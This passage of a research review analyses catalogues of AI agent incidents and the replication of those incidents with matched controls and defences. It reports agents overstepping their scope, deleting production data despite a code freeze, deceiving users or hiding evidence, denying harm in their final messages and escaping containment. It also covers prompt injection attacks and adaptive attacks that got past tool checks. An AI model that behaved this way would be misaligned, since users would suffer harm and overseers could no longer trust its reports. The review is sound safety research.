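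The broadest public catalogue is the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues froze on 5 September 2026 with 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. It covers cases in which an AI system acted, was attacked, or produced output that a person acted on. Some of the systems are physical machines with no language model. The registry excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, and chatbot jailbreaks that broke no concrete safeguard. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. For every record, they required a source they could open and a quotation that establishes the event. This proves that somebody made the claim, but not that every detail is right.

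Each record covers one event, campaign or vulnerability, however many people it affected, so a malware campaign with thousands of downloads counts the same as one user's deleted folder.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a narrower catalogue for ROGUE-AI, their system for rebuilding reported incidents and testing what caused them. It includes events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which a language-model agent acted through a tool and either caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Attacks demonstrated on shipped products are included, but not those on research prototypes.

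AI agents searched for incidents and found 253. Another agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem. It confirmed 168 records, corrected 76 (usually a number, a date or a model name), found 2 that their sources contradicted, and could not confirm 7. One of the contradicted records came from a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Classifying incidents from headlines seems unwise, since nearly a third of the records needed a correction.

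Wang and colleagues kept 199 of the 244 verified incidents as eligible for rebuilding. In each, an action the agent chose caused the harm. They dropped failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which the agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

The smallest catalogues serve more specific purposes. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) uses 62 failures to test its theory of how companies should govern agents. Of these, 35 come from the AI Incident Database, a long-running public collection, and nearly all the rest come from company postmortems and researchers' disclosures.

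*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a web page by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, covers 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR drew 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared 2 anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. That probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. The total also doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting on a quick review.

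Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub trackers of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used language models to narrow these to 789, then confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. All of these failures arose in ordinary use, without an attacker.

Whether recorded incidents are rising or falling depends on the collection. Eligible incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. In the collection by Telukunta and colleagues, the number fell from 37 in 2025 to 11 in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 19 a year.

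### Demonstrated attacks and realized harm

In 336 of the Registry's records, a generative AI agent acted, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. It would be easy to conclude that about a quarter of agent incidents hurt somebody. But the figure mostly depends on how events became public, as the counts for all 487 records show:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
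|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm was realized in 179 of 202 records of field attacks and safety failures, against 5 of 285 records of disclosures and demonstrations. Among the 336 records behind the 24% figure, the counts are 78 of 94 and 3 of 242. The overall share is low because disclosures and demonstrations make up 72% of those 336 records. If the two groups were the same size and had the same rates of harm, the share would be about 42%.

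A few prolific publishers also have a large effect on the share of records with realized harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and removing it raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues present these figures as sensitivity tests, not corrected estimates.

The same problem can make a control look more effective than the evidence warrants. In the Registry, realized harm appears in 8% of records in which a person had to approve the agent's actions and in 54% of records in which the agent was fully autonomous. This gap comes largely from the different mix of field events and research findings in the two groups, so it is not strong evidence for human confirmation. Only 2 of the 25 records that required approval came from the field, and both involved realized harm. Among fully autonomous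 agents, 33 of 59 records came from the field, and 30 of those involved realized harm.

Wang and colleagues group their 199 incidents by type of evidence. Besides the two groups compared below, they list 28 incidents from vendors' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports.

| | Attacks demonstrated by researchers | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 89 | 72 |
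| Involving an attacker | 88 | 10 |
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |

The harms also differ. The demonstrated prompt injections mostly disclosed data (44 cases) or changed systems without authorisation (27). Among the 72 incidents in the wild, the most common harm was data loss (32), followed by data disclosure and breaches of containment (10 each).

Part of the contrast arises because security researchers earn credit for finding new attacks, and few would write a paper to show that an agent can delete the wrong folder. Detection also differs, since a user whose photographs disappear usually notices, but the victim of a successful prompt injection may never find out. The 2 prompt injections recorded in the wild are therefore a minimum, and it is hard to say how much higher the true number is.

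The share of realized harm with no attacker is also lower in the Registry than in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Of the Registry's 81 records of realized harm by generative agents, 44 were field attacks, 34 (42%) were safety failures with no attacker, and 3 came from disclosures and demonstrations. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, the no-attacker share is 86% (62 of 72).

The exclusions most likely explain the gap. Wang and colleagues exclude agents working for a malicious owner and count campaigns from threat reports separately, while the Registry includes misuse and gives a campaign its own record. The dates and search methods also differ, so the exclusions may not explain all of it. The claim that most real harm involves no attacker seems reasonable for agents whose owners mean well, but it is much less certain for all the harm that agents do.

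### What the labels blame

Wang and colleagues give each incident one root cause:

| Root cause | What happened | Incidents (of 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent followed text from a web page, email or similar source | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | The agent took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 27 |
| Goal overreach | The agent left its scope to reach its goal | 27 |
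| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 |
| Untrusted component | A tool or package was malicious, or changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | The agent broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 |
| Fabrication | The agent stated false facts that someone relied on | 6 |
| Failure escalation | The agent's recovery from an error grew into the harm | 2 |
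| Manipulation | A person or another agent talked it into the action | 1 |

The order is quite different for real-world incidents. Wrong target is the most common, with 23 of 72 incidents, followed by unchecked authority with 21, goal overreach with 10 and instruction disregard with 7.

These causes are not layers, and the rule for choosing among them favours model-centred explanations. When a report supports several causes, the labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision, and they use "unchecked authority" only when nothing else fits. If an agent deletes the wrong database and no one had to confirm the deletion, they label the incident "wrong target", and the missing confirmation is not counted. The 27 incidents labelled "unchecked authority" therefore probably understate how often a permission check was missing.

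Telukunta and colleagues sort incidents by the layers of their own architecture: the single agent, groups of interacting agents, human oversight, and operations such as monitoring and rollback. They assign each failure to the earliest layer that could have interrupted it. By this rule, 52 of the 62 failures (84%) belong to the single-agent layer, 7 to groups of agents, 2 to human oversight and 1 to operations.

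The single-agent layer includes narrowly scoped credentials, spending caps enforced outside the prompt, and circuit breakers that cut off a misbehaving agent. It therefore mixes controls on the model with parts of the permission system, so the 84% should not be read as the model's share. The rule is also a version of the first-opportunity rule, which favours early layers. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that it pushes incidents into the first layer by construction, and they put more weight on their secondary labels, under which 51 of the 62 failures involve at least one further layer.

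The GitHub study allows several labels per incident. The most common are violations of the user's constraints (221 of 547), destructive operations (134), bypassed authorisation (100), lost context (89) and unsupported claims to have done something (86). Al Hasan and Biswas rate 326 of the failures as high or critical severity. The models look responsible for nearly everything on this list partly because of how the sample was chosen. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 19 systems and dropped 6 agent frameworks because their trackers mostly contained interface bugs, setup errors and other problems with the tools.

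*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) included such frameworks and found a different kind of problem. It analysed 385 faults from 40 agent projects, 234 of them from frameworks. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28%) and changes in the software that a project depended on (22%). These are ordinary software faults rather than security incidents, so they do not contradict the GitHub study. But they suggest that the choice of issue tracker largely determines whether the model or the software around it is blamed.

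METR's *Progress Report* (2026) scores each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest is resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

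The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs in any of the 44 incidents. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all of them, if anyone had applied it. This inference comes closer to attributing incidents to a layer than most of the labels above, because it concerns what a control could have done. But monitoring may only detect an action after it has happened, so the scores do not show whether a permission rule or a sandbox would have stopped it. METR includes only deliberate departures from the user's intention, so the model layer failed in every case by definition.

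### How far the coders agree

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two coders, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they actually achieved, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues had a model relabel the 72 incidents in the wild without showing it the existing labels. Its answer on whether there was an attacker matched the existing label for 66 incidents, or 92%. Kappa was only 0.68, because most of these incidents have no attacker and the two sets of labels would have matched on about 74% by chance. For the root cause, which has many more possible answers, the model matched only 55 of the 72 labels, but kappa was slightly higher at 0.70.

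Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced the original labels. Their agreement ranged from 0.88 on the type of attacker to 0.65 on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm, so the least reliable label is one that matters a great deal for attribution. The two models' labels differed in at least one category for 134 incidents, and a third model, GPT-5.6-luna, resolved the differences. The same third model did the later relabelling, so that check was not fully independent. One of the researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final attacker and root-cause labels in all of them. This is reassuring, although it is easier to agree with an existing label than to choose it independently.

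Telukunta and colleagues had one model code 363 candidate incidents twice, with differently worded instructions, and agreement (kappa) between the two rounds was 0.83. When a model from another company followed the original instructions, kappa fell to 0.643. Most of the new disagreements were about whether a candidate involved an agent. Settling them enlarged the collection from 50 incidents to 62.

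Agreement was much lower on the secondary labels. For each incident, Telukunta and colleagues divided the number of secondary layers that both companies' models chose by the number that at least one chose. This ratio averaged 0.173. Adjudication may have improved the final labels, but the finding that 82% of failures involve several layers depends on the secondary labels, so it deserves little weight.

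Human coders did best, after a lot of preparation. Al Hasan and Biswas trained two annotators on 100 shared issues, then tested them on 30 and 39 more, and kappa against the first author's labels was 0.93 and 1.00. In a study by Shah and colleagues, two people deciding which software projects counted as agent projects raised their kappa from 0.32 to 0.83 after refining their written criteria.

The Registry has no kappa, the usual measure of agreement between coders. One curator made or settled the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to call this independent coding. They also mark 113 records in which the AI system's role is debatable. Depending on how these are resolved, 27% to 42% of all records in which an agent acted could count as realized harm.

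Some of the people who collect and code incidents have a stake in the results. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and such a company benefits from a long list of agent failures. They disclose this conflict and repeatedly warn against reading their counts as risk estimates, which works against their employer's interest. They also plan an independent process for corrections, but it was not yet running when they froze the data. Telukunta and colleagues were testing their own framework, and the first author settled every disagreement. AI companies decide which of their models' failures appear in system cards.

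### The missing controls

Coding an incident by layer requires knowing which controls existed and what each one did. For 390 of the Registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information about how controls performed. The level of access the agent's tools had is unknown in all 487.

Suppose that 49 of the 97 records with some information on controls describe an attacker getting past one. The share for the whole Registry could then be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 390 incidents involved this, to 90%, if all of them did. Extrapolating from the 97 would also be unreliable, because people seldom report controls that worked, and a source that discusses controls in detail may do so because one failed in an interesting way. Kumar and colleagues leave control outcomes out of their statistics because too few records cover them.

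None of the other catalogues records a status for each of the five layers, so they do not fill this gap. They can still help an analyst find incidents and, with some care, tell real harm from demonstrations and attacks from accidents. But getting last-opportunity counts requires recoding each incident from its most detailed source, and for many incidents the result will be "unknown".

### What a report would need to contain

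According to Wang and colleagues, incident reports rarely identify the exact model, its system prompt or the software it ran in. They also tend to omit the earlier conversation between the user and the agent, and what the agent had just read from its tools when it took the harmful step. Several attempts to rebuild an incident failed at first because the report left out a small product detail, such as the fact that the interface displayed images in the agent's replies.

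The agent's own account is a poor substitute. In 77 of 136 sessions where a rebuilt incident ended in harm, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

Those details mostly concern the model. Attributing an incident to a layer also requires the settings and logs of the controls around the model. The last column below compares a full list of fields with the minimum that SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, sets for reports of critical safety incidents.

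| Field | Use in attribution | In SB 53's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Date and description of the event | Fixes the action and which products were then available | Yes, in a "short and plain statement" |
| Who suffered harm, and how much | Separates realized harm from a demonstration | Only as far as it explains why the incident qualifies |
| Model, version and system prompt | Model layer | No |
| Conversation and tool outputs before the action | Shows whether anything revealed the danger | No |
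| Classifier verdicts | Classifier | No |
| Credentials, permission rules and approvals | Permission system | No |
| Sandbox settings | Sandbox | No |
| Network rules and destinations contacted | Egress control | No |
| Recent changes to any control | Separates "disabled" from "misconfigured" | No |
| Alerts, response times and recovery | Monitoring and damage limitation | No |

Under the reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, developers must report the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short statement, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to file the report, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which runs the scheme, could presumably ask for more than this minimum.

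Few of the incidents in the catalogues would qualify under California's SB 53. A State Assembly committee analysis of the bill lists the qualifying events: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, far more harm than the Replit deletion caused.

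Before filing a report under SB 53, someone also has to weigh the model's role against that of the surrounding system. This is because the definition of catastrophic risk in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". The report need not describe the surrounding system, however. The model's developer must file the report, although a separate deployer will often know more about the permissions and network rules.

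The reports developers file are exempt from public records requests. They can go to the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even those copies may have trade secrets redacted. The public will get only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, which is unlikely to let anyone classify individual incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary.

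The EU AI Act comes somewhat closer to requiring the information needed for attribution. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report "relevant information" about them to regulators, along with possible corrective measures. The article does not list specific fields, but the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for a root-cause analysis from developers who sign it, including any safety measures that failed or were circumvented. Those reports go to regulators, so they do not by themselves give independent analysts the missing data on controls.

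## Testing the blamed cause by rebuilding the incident

An analyst who cannot get a company's logs can still test part of what an incident report claims by rebuilding the situation, putting an agent in it and checking whether the harm happens again. Wang and colleagues did this for 96 incidents with ROGUE-AI, a pipeline in which AI agents find the reports, build the tests and review each other's builds.

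Security researchers have long reproduced software flaws from public descriptions, and AI agents can now do much of that work. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system that rebuilt 428 of 841 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, with working exploits, at an average cost of $2.77 each. One working exploit proves that a program has a flaw, but an agent incident also depends on a model's decision, which can change from one run to the next. A single harmful run is therefore much weaker evidence of what caused the incident. Testing a suspected cause takes repeated runs both with and without it.

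### From report to experiment

Wang and colleagues treat a report as a causal claim with five parts: a task *T*, an environment *E*, a hazard *H*, an action *a* and a harm *h*. The hazard is the part of the environment that the report blames. According to the claim, an agent that gets the task in that environment takes the action and so causes the harm, and this happens more often with the hazard than without it. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is

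τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)].

The notation do(*H*) means the experimenters put the hazard in place themselves, and do(¬*H*) means they took it out. If they only compared real environments that happened to have the hazard with others that didn't, some other difference between the two groups might explain the harm. The report is right about model *M* if τ_M is above zero.

To estimate τ_M, a coding agent builds two offline copies of the incident. One copy, the incident condition, contains the hazard, and the other, the matched control, removes the hazard but keeps whatever made the action attractive. If the hazard is a prompt injection, the control has neutral text of the same length in the same place. The model under test then attempts the task several times in each copy. After each attempt, called a session, ordinary code checks the files, database rows, payments, sent mail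 and network log to determine whether the harm occurred, without relying on the model's own account.

A rebuild has to meet five validity conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of acting causes the harm in the incident condition | A deliberately reckless script and a model told to be reckless both cause it |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of acting causes the harm in the control | Reckless runs in the control end without harm |
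| Minimal difference | The two copies differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | An ordinary attempt at the task meets the hazard, with no stronger inducement than the report describes | A model from another company walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | The builders link each element to a sentence in the report |

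If a rebuild meets the first three conditions, the difference between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that rebuild. The natural path and fidelity to the report determine how far the estimate applies to the original incident.

Because the harm must be impossible without the hazard, even a reckless agent cannot cause it in the control. The control rate is therefore near zero by design, and τ_M is practically the same as the harm rate in the incident condition. The control still helps reveal mistakes, such as a check that counts harmless actions as harm, but it doesn't distinguish the blamed hazard from other possible explanations, such as a badly worded task. Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to do that.

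### The Replit rebuild

In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agent works in a container with no outside connection, and its instructions declare a code freeze. The user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. The project's documentation mentions that the preview, test and production versions all share one database. The test suite recreates the table of executives each time it runs, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The shared database comes from the reports, but the test suite appears to be a reconstruction of how the agent deleted the data.

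Wang and colleagues tested five models in this rebuild: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents wiped the production records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the report's claim about the shared database.

The models behind this average differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 6 sessions or in 60 later repetitions. GPT-5.6-sol did none in 3 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in 1 of 3. Most of the harm must therefore have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

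These runs used a simple agent loop written for the study. Wang and colleagues also tested two shipped coding products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the same rebuilt incident. Both ran unattended and skipped their approval prompts. Neither caused harm in its 3 sessions, because both models stopped at the code freeze and asked for permission. With only 3 sessions each, the true rate of harm for either product could be as high as 56%, so the results provide little evidence about whether the products are safer than the study's own loop.

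The coding of this incident left open whether a better model would have obeyed the freeze. Some models clearly do now, and in the two products the models obeyed it without help from approval prompts. But all five models are newer than July 2025, so the entry for the best product available then stays "unknown".

### How often the harm came back

Altogether, Wang and colleagues built 108 replications, since some incidents got more than one, and ran 6,439 sessions to completion. The five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions:

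| Model | Incident sessions with harm | Control sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because every incident session leads the agent towards a known hazard and most ordinary tasks don't.

Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications (96 of 108), but that figure combines two stages of testing. In the main runs, at least one model caused harm in 57 replications (53%). Of those, 32 passed a statistical test against their controls, 23 showed harm too rarely to pass it, and 2 had no control. The remaining 51 went through a second stage. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, caused the harm in 23 of them with no change to the build. Another 16 reproduced the harm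 after a revision, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out.

One harmful session by any model is enough to count as a reproduction, so the 89% figure shows that agents can plausibly do what most reports describe. The 18% to 33% range better indicates what recent models still do.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did somewhat better. On 63 replications, it caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. It couldn't be compared on the rest, partly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of them.

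The 12 replications that never produced harm don't show that the original incident reports were false. Seven involve destructive commands or cloud operations, and their reports include the harmful command but little of what led up to it. Other incidents depend on weaknesses in real infrastructure that nobody can rebuild offline. For the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, in which agents given impossible tasks began coordinating on a message board they hadn't been assigned. The security company Gensee reproduced part of the later escape with a live agent, but without a matched control.

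The result for any single incident is less reliable than the totals. As a check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions in the new builds and 11 of 33 in the old ones, but for 5 of the 11 incidents, the incident repeated in one version and not the other. In 7 of the 108 replications, no control meets the minimal-difference condition. In 2 more, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any email the agent sends counts as harm and the result mostly measures the server's behavior.

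### Harm with and without an attacker

The harm rates differ a great deal by root cause:

| Replications | Number | Lowest rate among the five models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 48 | 20% | 31% |
| Attacker | 60 | 13% | 37% |
| Untrusted component | 13 | 49% | 73% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 44% |
| Goal overreach | 9 | 21% | 45% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17% | 21% |
| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0% | 28% |
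| Instruction disregard | 8 | 0% | 30% |
| Fabrication | 4 | 0% | 20% |
| Failure escalation | 2 | 0% | 17% |
| Manipulation | 2 | 0% | 0% |

As Wang and colleagues emphasise, all five models did more harm when there was no attacker than when they faced a prompt injection, although for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the gap is a single percentage point (29% against 28%). But across all the replications with an attacker, three of the five models did more harm than in those without one, so the pattern does not hold for attackers in general.

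Malicious components account for much of this. In these replications, the user asks the agent to install or use a tool, and the agent follows the tool's setup steps as the tool's author intended, so it has no reason to treat this as a hijacking. Some of the tools also do their damage as soon as the agent calls them, which leaves the model little chance to change course.

By contrast, the choice of model seems to matter most for injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28%. In twelve replications based on publicised exploits against shipped products, the five models together caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The hostile text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions that have logs, so the model itself often prevented harm.

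### Warning the agent

A matched control establishes that removing the hazard removes the harm. To find out why the agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues kept the hazard and changed one other thing at a time. Each model repeated the 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm most reliably, so the starting rates were very high:

| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
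|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| User restates the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note told the agent that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions (2.5%) with such notes, compared with 58% when the note gave the fact without the consequence. The neutral note was as long as the full warning, so interrupting the agent does not by itself explain the reduction in harm.

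These warnings belong to the model layer, like any other text in the prompt, even if a tool supplies them. Someone must know about the hazard in advance to write them. An operator who knows that the tests will wipe live data could give the tests another database instead. Warnings seem more useful for toolmakers, who know what their commands do but cannot control where customers run them.

Wang and colleagues then took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step in each, and had the same model choose that step again with one change to its context. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure around it, at least halved the harm. In 53, a warning in either the first or the last tool output halved the harm, so the agent had apparently never seen the hazard. In 42, no edit helped, not even a warning immediately before the step. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash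 account for 37 of these 42 sessions.

When a model reads a plain warning and proceeds anyway, the failure is attributable to the model. If it has never seen the hazard, it can avoid it only by investigating further or asking. Most incident reports don't distinguish between these cases and record only that an agent did something destructive.

### The defended runs

The most direct evidence about layers comes from sessions in which Wang and colleagues kept the hazard and added a defence. They took the defences from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes and grouped them into four kinds. For 25 of the 62 defended replications, they also wrote an adaptive variant, reworking the situation with that defence in mind. The totals below pool the five models.

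| Defence | Closest layer | Sessions with harm | With an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | Model, or classifier where a second model monitors actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | Permission system | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | Permission system | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | Permission system or egress control | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

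Instructions and labels are defences such as an extra rule in the prompt or markings that separate trusted from untrusted text. How well they work depends on the model. With these defences, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 39 sessions, but Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 39 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 10 of 39.

Tool-layer checks, such as lists of allowed destinations, narrowly scoped credentials and spending caps, stopped nearly all the harm until the situation changed, and then let more than a quarter of it through. The failures were mostly in checks that recognise an action by its outward form. The weakness is in those rules rather than in the tool layer itself, since a credential that cannot delete production data blocks the deletion however the agent phrases it.

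Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide what the agent may do with it. It performed best under adaptive testing, and its few failures occurred only with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The perfect score for confirmation should be interpreted with more caution, because the simulated user approves only actions that the task asked for and never gets tired. Real people do much worse, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. The score therefore reflects what the permission system could achieve with an ideal approver.

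Requiring confirmation may keep an agent from finishing its task, even with an ideal approver. GPT-5.6-luna finished the user's task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation, against 94 of 234 without any defence, probably because it waited at the prompt or because the user declined a step that the task needed. With data-flow tracking, it finished 18 of 27. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without any defence. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, finished 21 of 27 with confirmation and 120 of 234 without. The defended and undefended figures cover different sets of replications, so confirmation may not have caused the drop for GPT-5.6-luna or the gains for the other models.

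The same problem affects the comparison between defences. Each kind of defence ran on its own selection of incidents. About half of all replications produced no harm in the main runs even without a defence, so some of the harmless results with a defence would have been harmless without it. None of the four kinds of defence isolates the sandbox.

One replication avoids these problems by changing only one setting of one control. In it, a user approves a third-party tool, and the tool's publisher later makes it harmful. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the software tied the approval to the tool's name, and in 0 of 16 when it tied the approval to a fingerprint of the tool's description and rechecked that fingerprint at every call. The permission system could clearly have stopped this incident, and the model rarely stopped it.

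An analyst should code that incident as a misconfigured permission system if the deployer could have chosen approval by content and didn't, and as a circumvented control if the product offered only approval by name. In the second case, the permission system couldn't have stopped the harm under the "correctly configured" standard, but it could have under "best product then available" if another product offered approval by content.

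### Why a 2% share does not make the model unimportant

Wang and colleagues found that differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. They conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task. Improving models is still worthwhile.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each face the same ten incidents. Both models always do harm in four of them, neither ever does in another four, and in the last two model A always does and model B never does. Model A does harm in 60% of cases and model B in 40%, so replacing A with B prevents a third of the harm. Yet the difference between the models accounts for only 4% of the variance in harm, while differences between incidents account for 80%. If the analyst drops the eight incidents on which the models agree,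 the models' share rises to 100%, although neither model has changed.

The real data show a similar pattern. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. The 69 replications on which the models agree raise the share attributed to the environment. But the average harm rate falls by nearly half, from 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 18% for GPT-5.6-luna.

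The choice of models matters just as much. The variance calculation covers five models that were current in 2026. Older or weaker models caused harm in 23 replications where none of these five did, so including them would probably increase the share of variance attributed to the model.

Geneticists know this problem from debates about heritability, the share of variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. According to *Diversity and its causes*, the biologist Richard Lewontin objected that these shares depend on which genotypes and environments a researcher samples, so they don't measure causal importance. Nearly the same objection applies to AI agent incidents, with models in place of genotypes.

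It would also be wrong to credit the 75% to containment. The figure covers replications that differ in their tasks, tools, pressure on the agent, and how visible the hazard is. Some hazards, such as Replit's shared database, are in effect missing controls, but others, such as an amount of cryptocurrency in an unexpected unit, are not. Comparing a low harm rate in one replication with a high one in another doesn't show what a better sandbox would have done in either.

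Researchers who vary the software around the model get quite different shares. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding-agent frameworks with five models on harmless requests. The agent went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. The framework explained 56.1% of the variation in this rate between framework-model pairs, the model 20.8%, and the interaction between the two 23.1%. A large interaction means that a model's ranking depends on the framework. For example, GLM-5 overstepped in 8% of runs in Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands.

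A framework combines instructions, tools and default permissions, so it isn't a control layer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of overeager behavior ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the framework, and that models within one framework differed by up to 15.9 percentage points. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates of the four frameworks, at 0.2% to 4.5%.

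In *SNARE*, however, OpenHands was the worst, averaging 36%. The two studies share most of their researchers and test the same four frameworks, but *SNARE* concentrates its runs on scenarios that tend to trigger the behaviour, adds pressure to them, and counts any unrequested addition or deletion of a file. A framework's results can evidently depend on such choices, so neither the 56.1% nor the 2% is a fixed value.

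The software around a model can have a large effect in particular cases even when its average effect is small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed 60,112 test results and found an average effect close to zero, but the effect reached 47.5 percentage points for one model on one benchmark. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the framework could raise the rate of successful attacks on the same model more than fourfold. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) suggests that the framework matters more for strong models, since weaker ones tend to do harm in any framework.

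### The layer-by-layer experiment

To learn which layers could have stopped an incident, researchers would have to keep the incident fixed and switch the layers on and off. With five layers, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Researchers can remove the classifier, permission system, sandbox and egress control. They can't switch off the fifth layer, the model's judgement, in the same way, but they could compare a careful model with one told to act recklessly, as Wang and colleagues already do when they check their builds.

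The most useful runs leave everything as it was in the incident and add one working control. They measure Bᵢ(*s*), which appears in the definition of the last-opportunity layer. A control counts only if it also allows the assigned work, so a sandbox that prevents every deletion by breaking the test suite would not count. The experimenters would therefore have to record whether the agent finished its task as well as whether it did harm.

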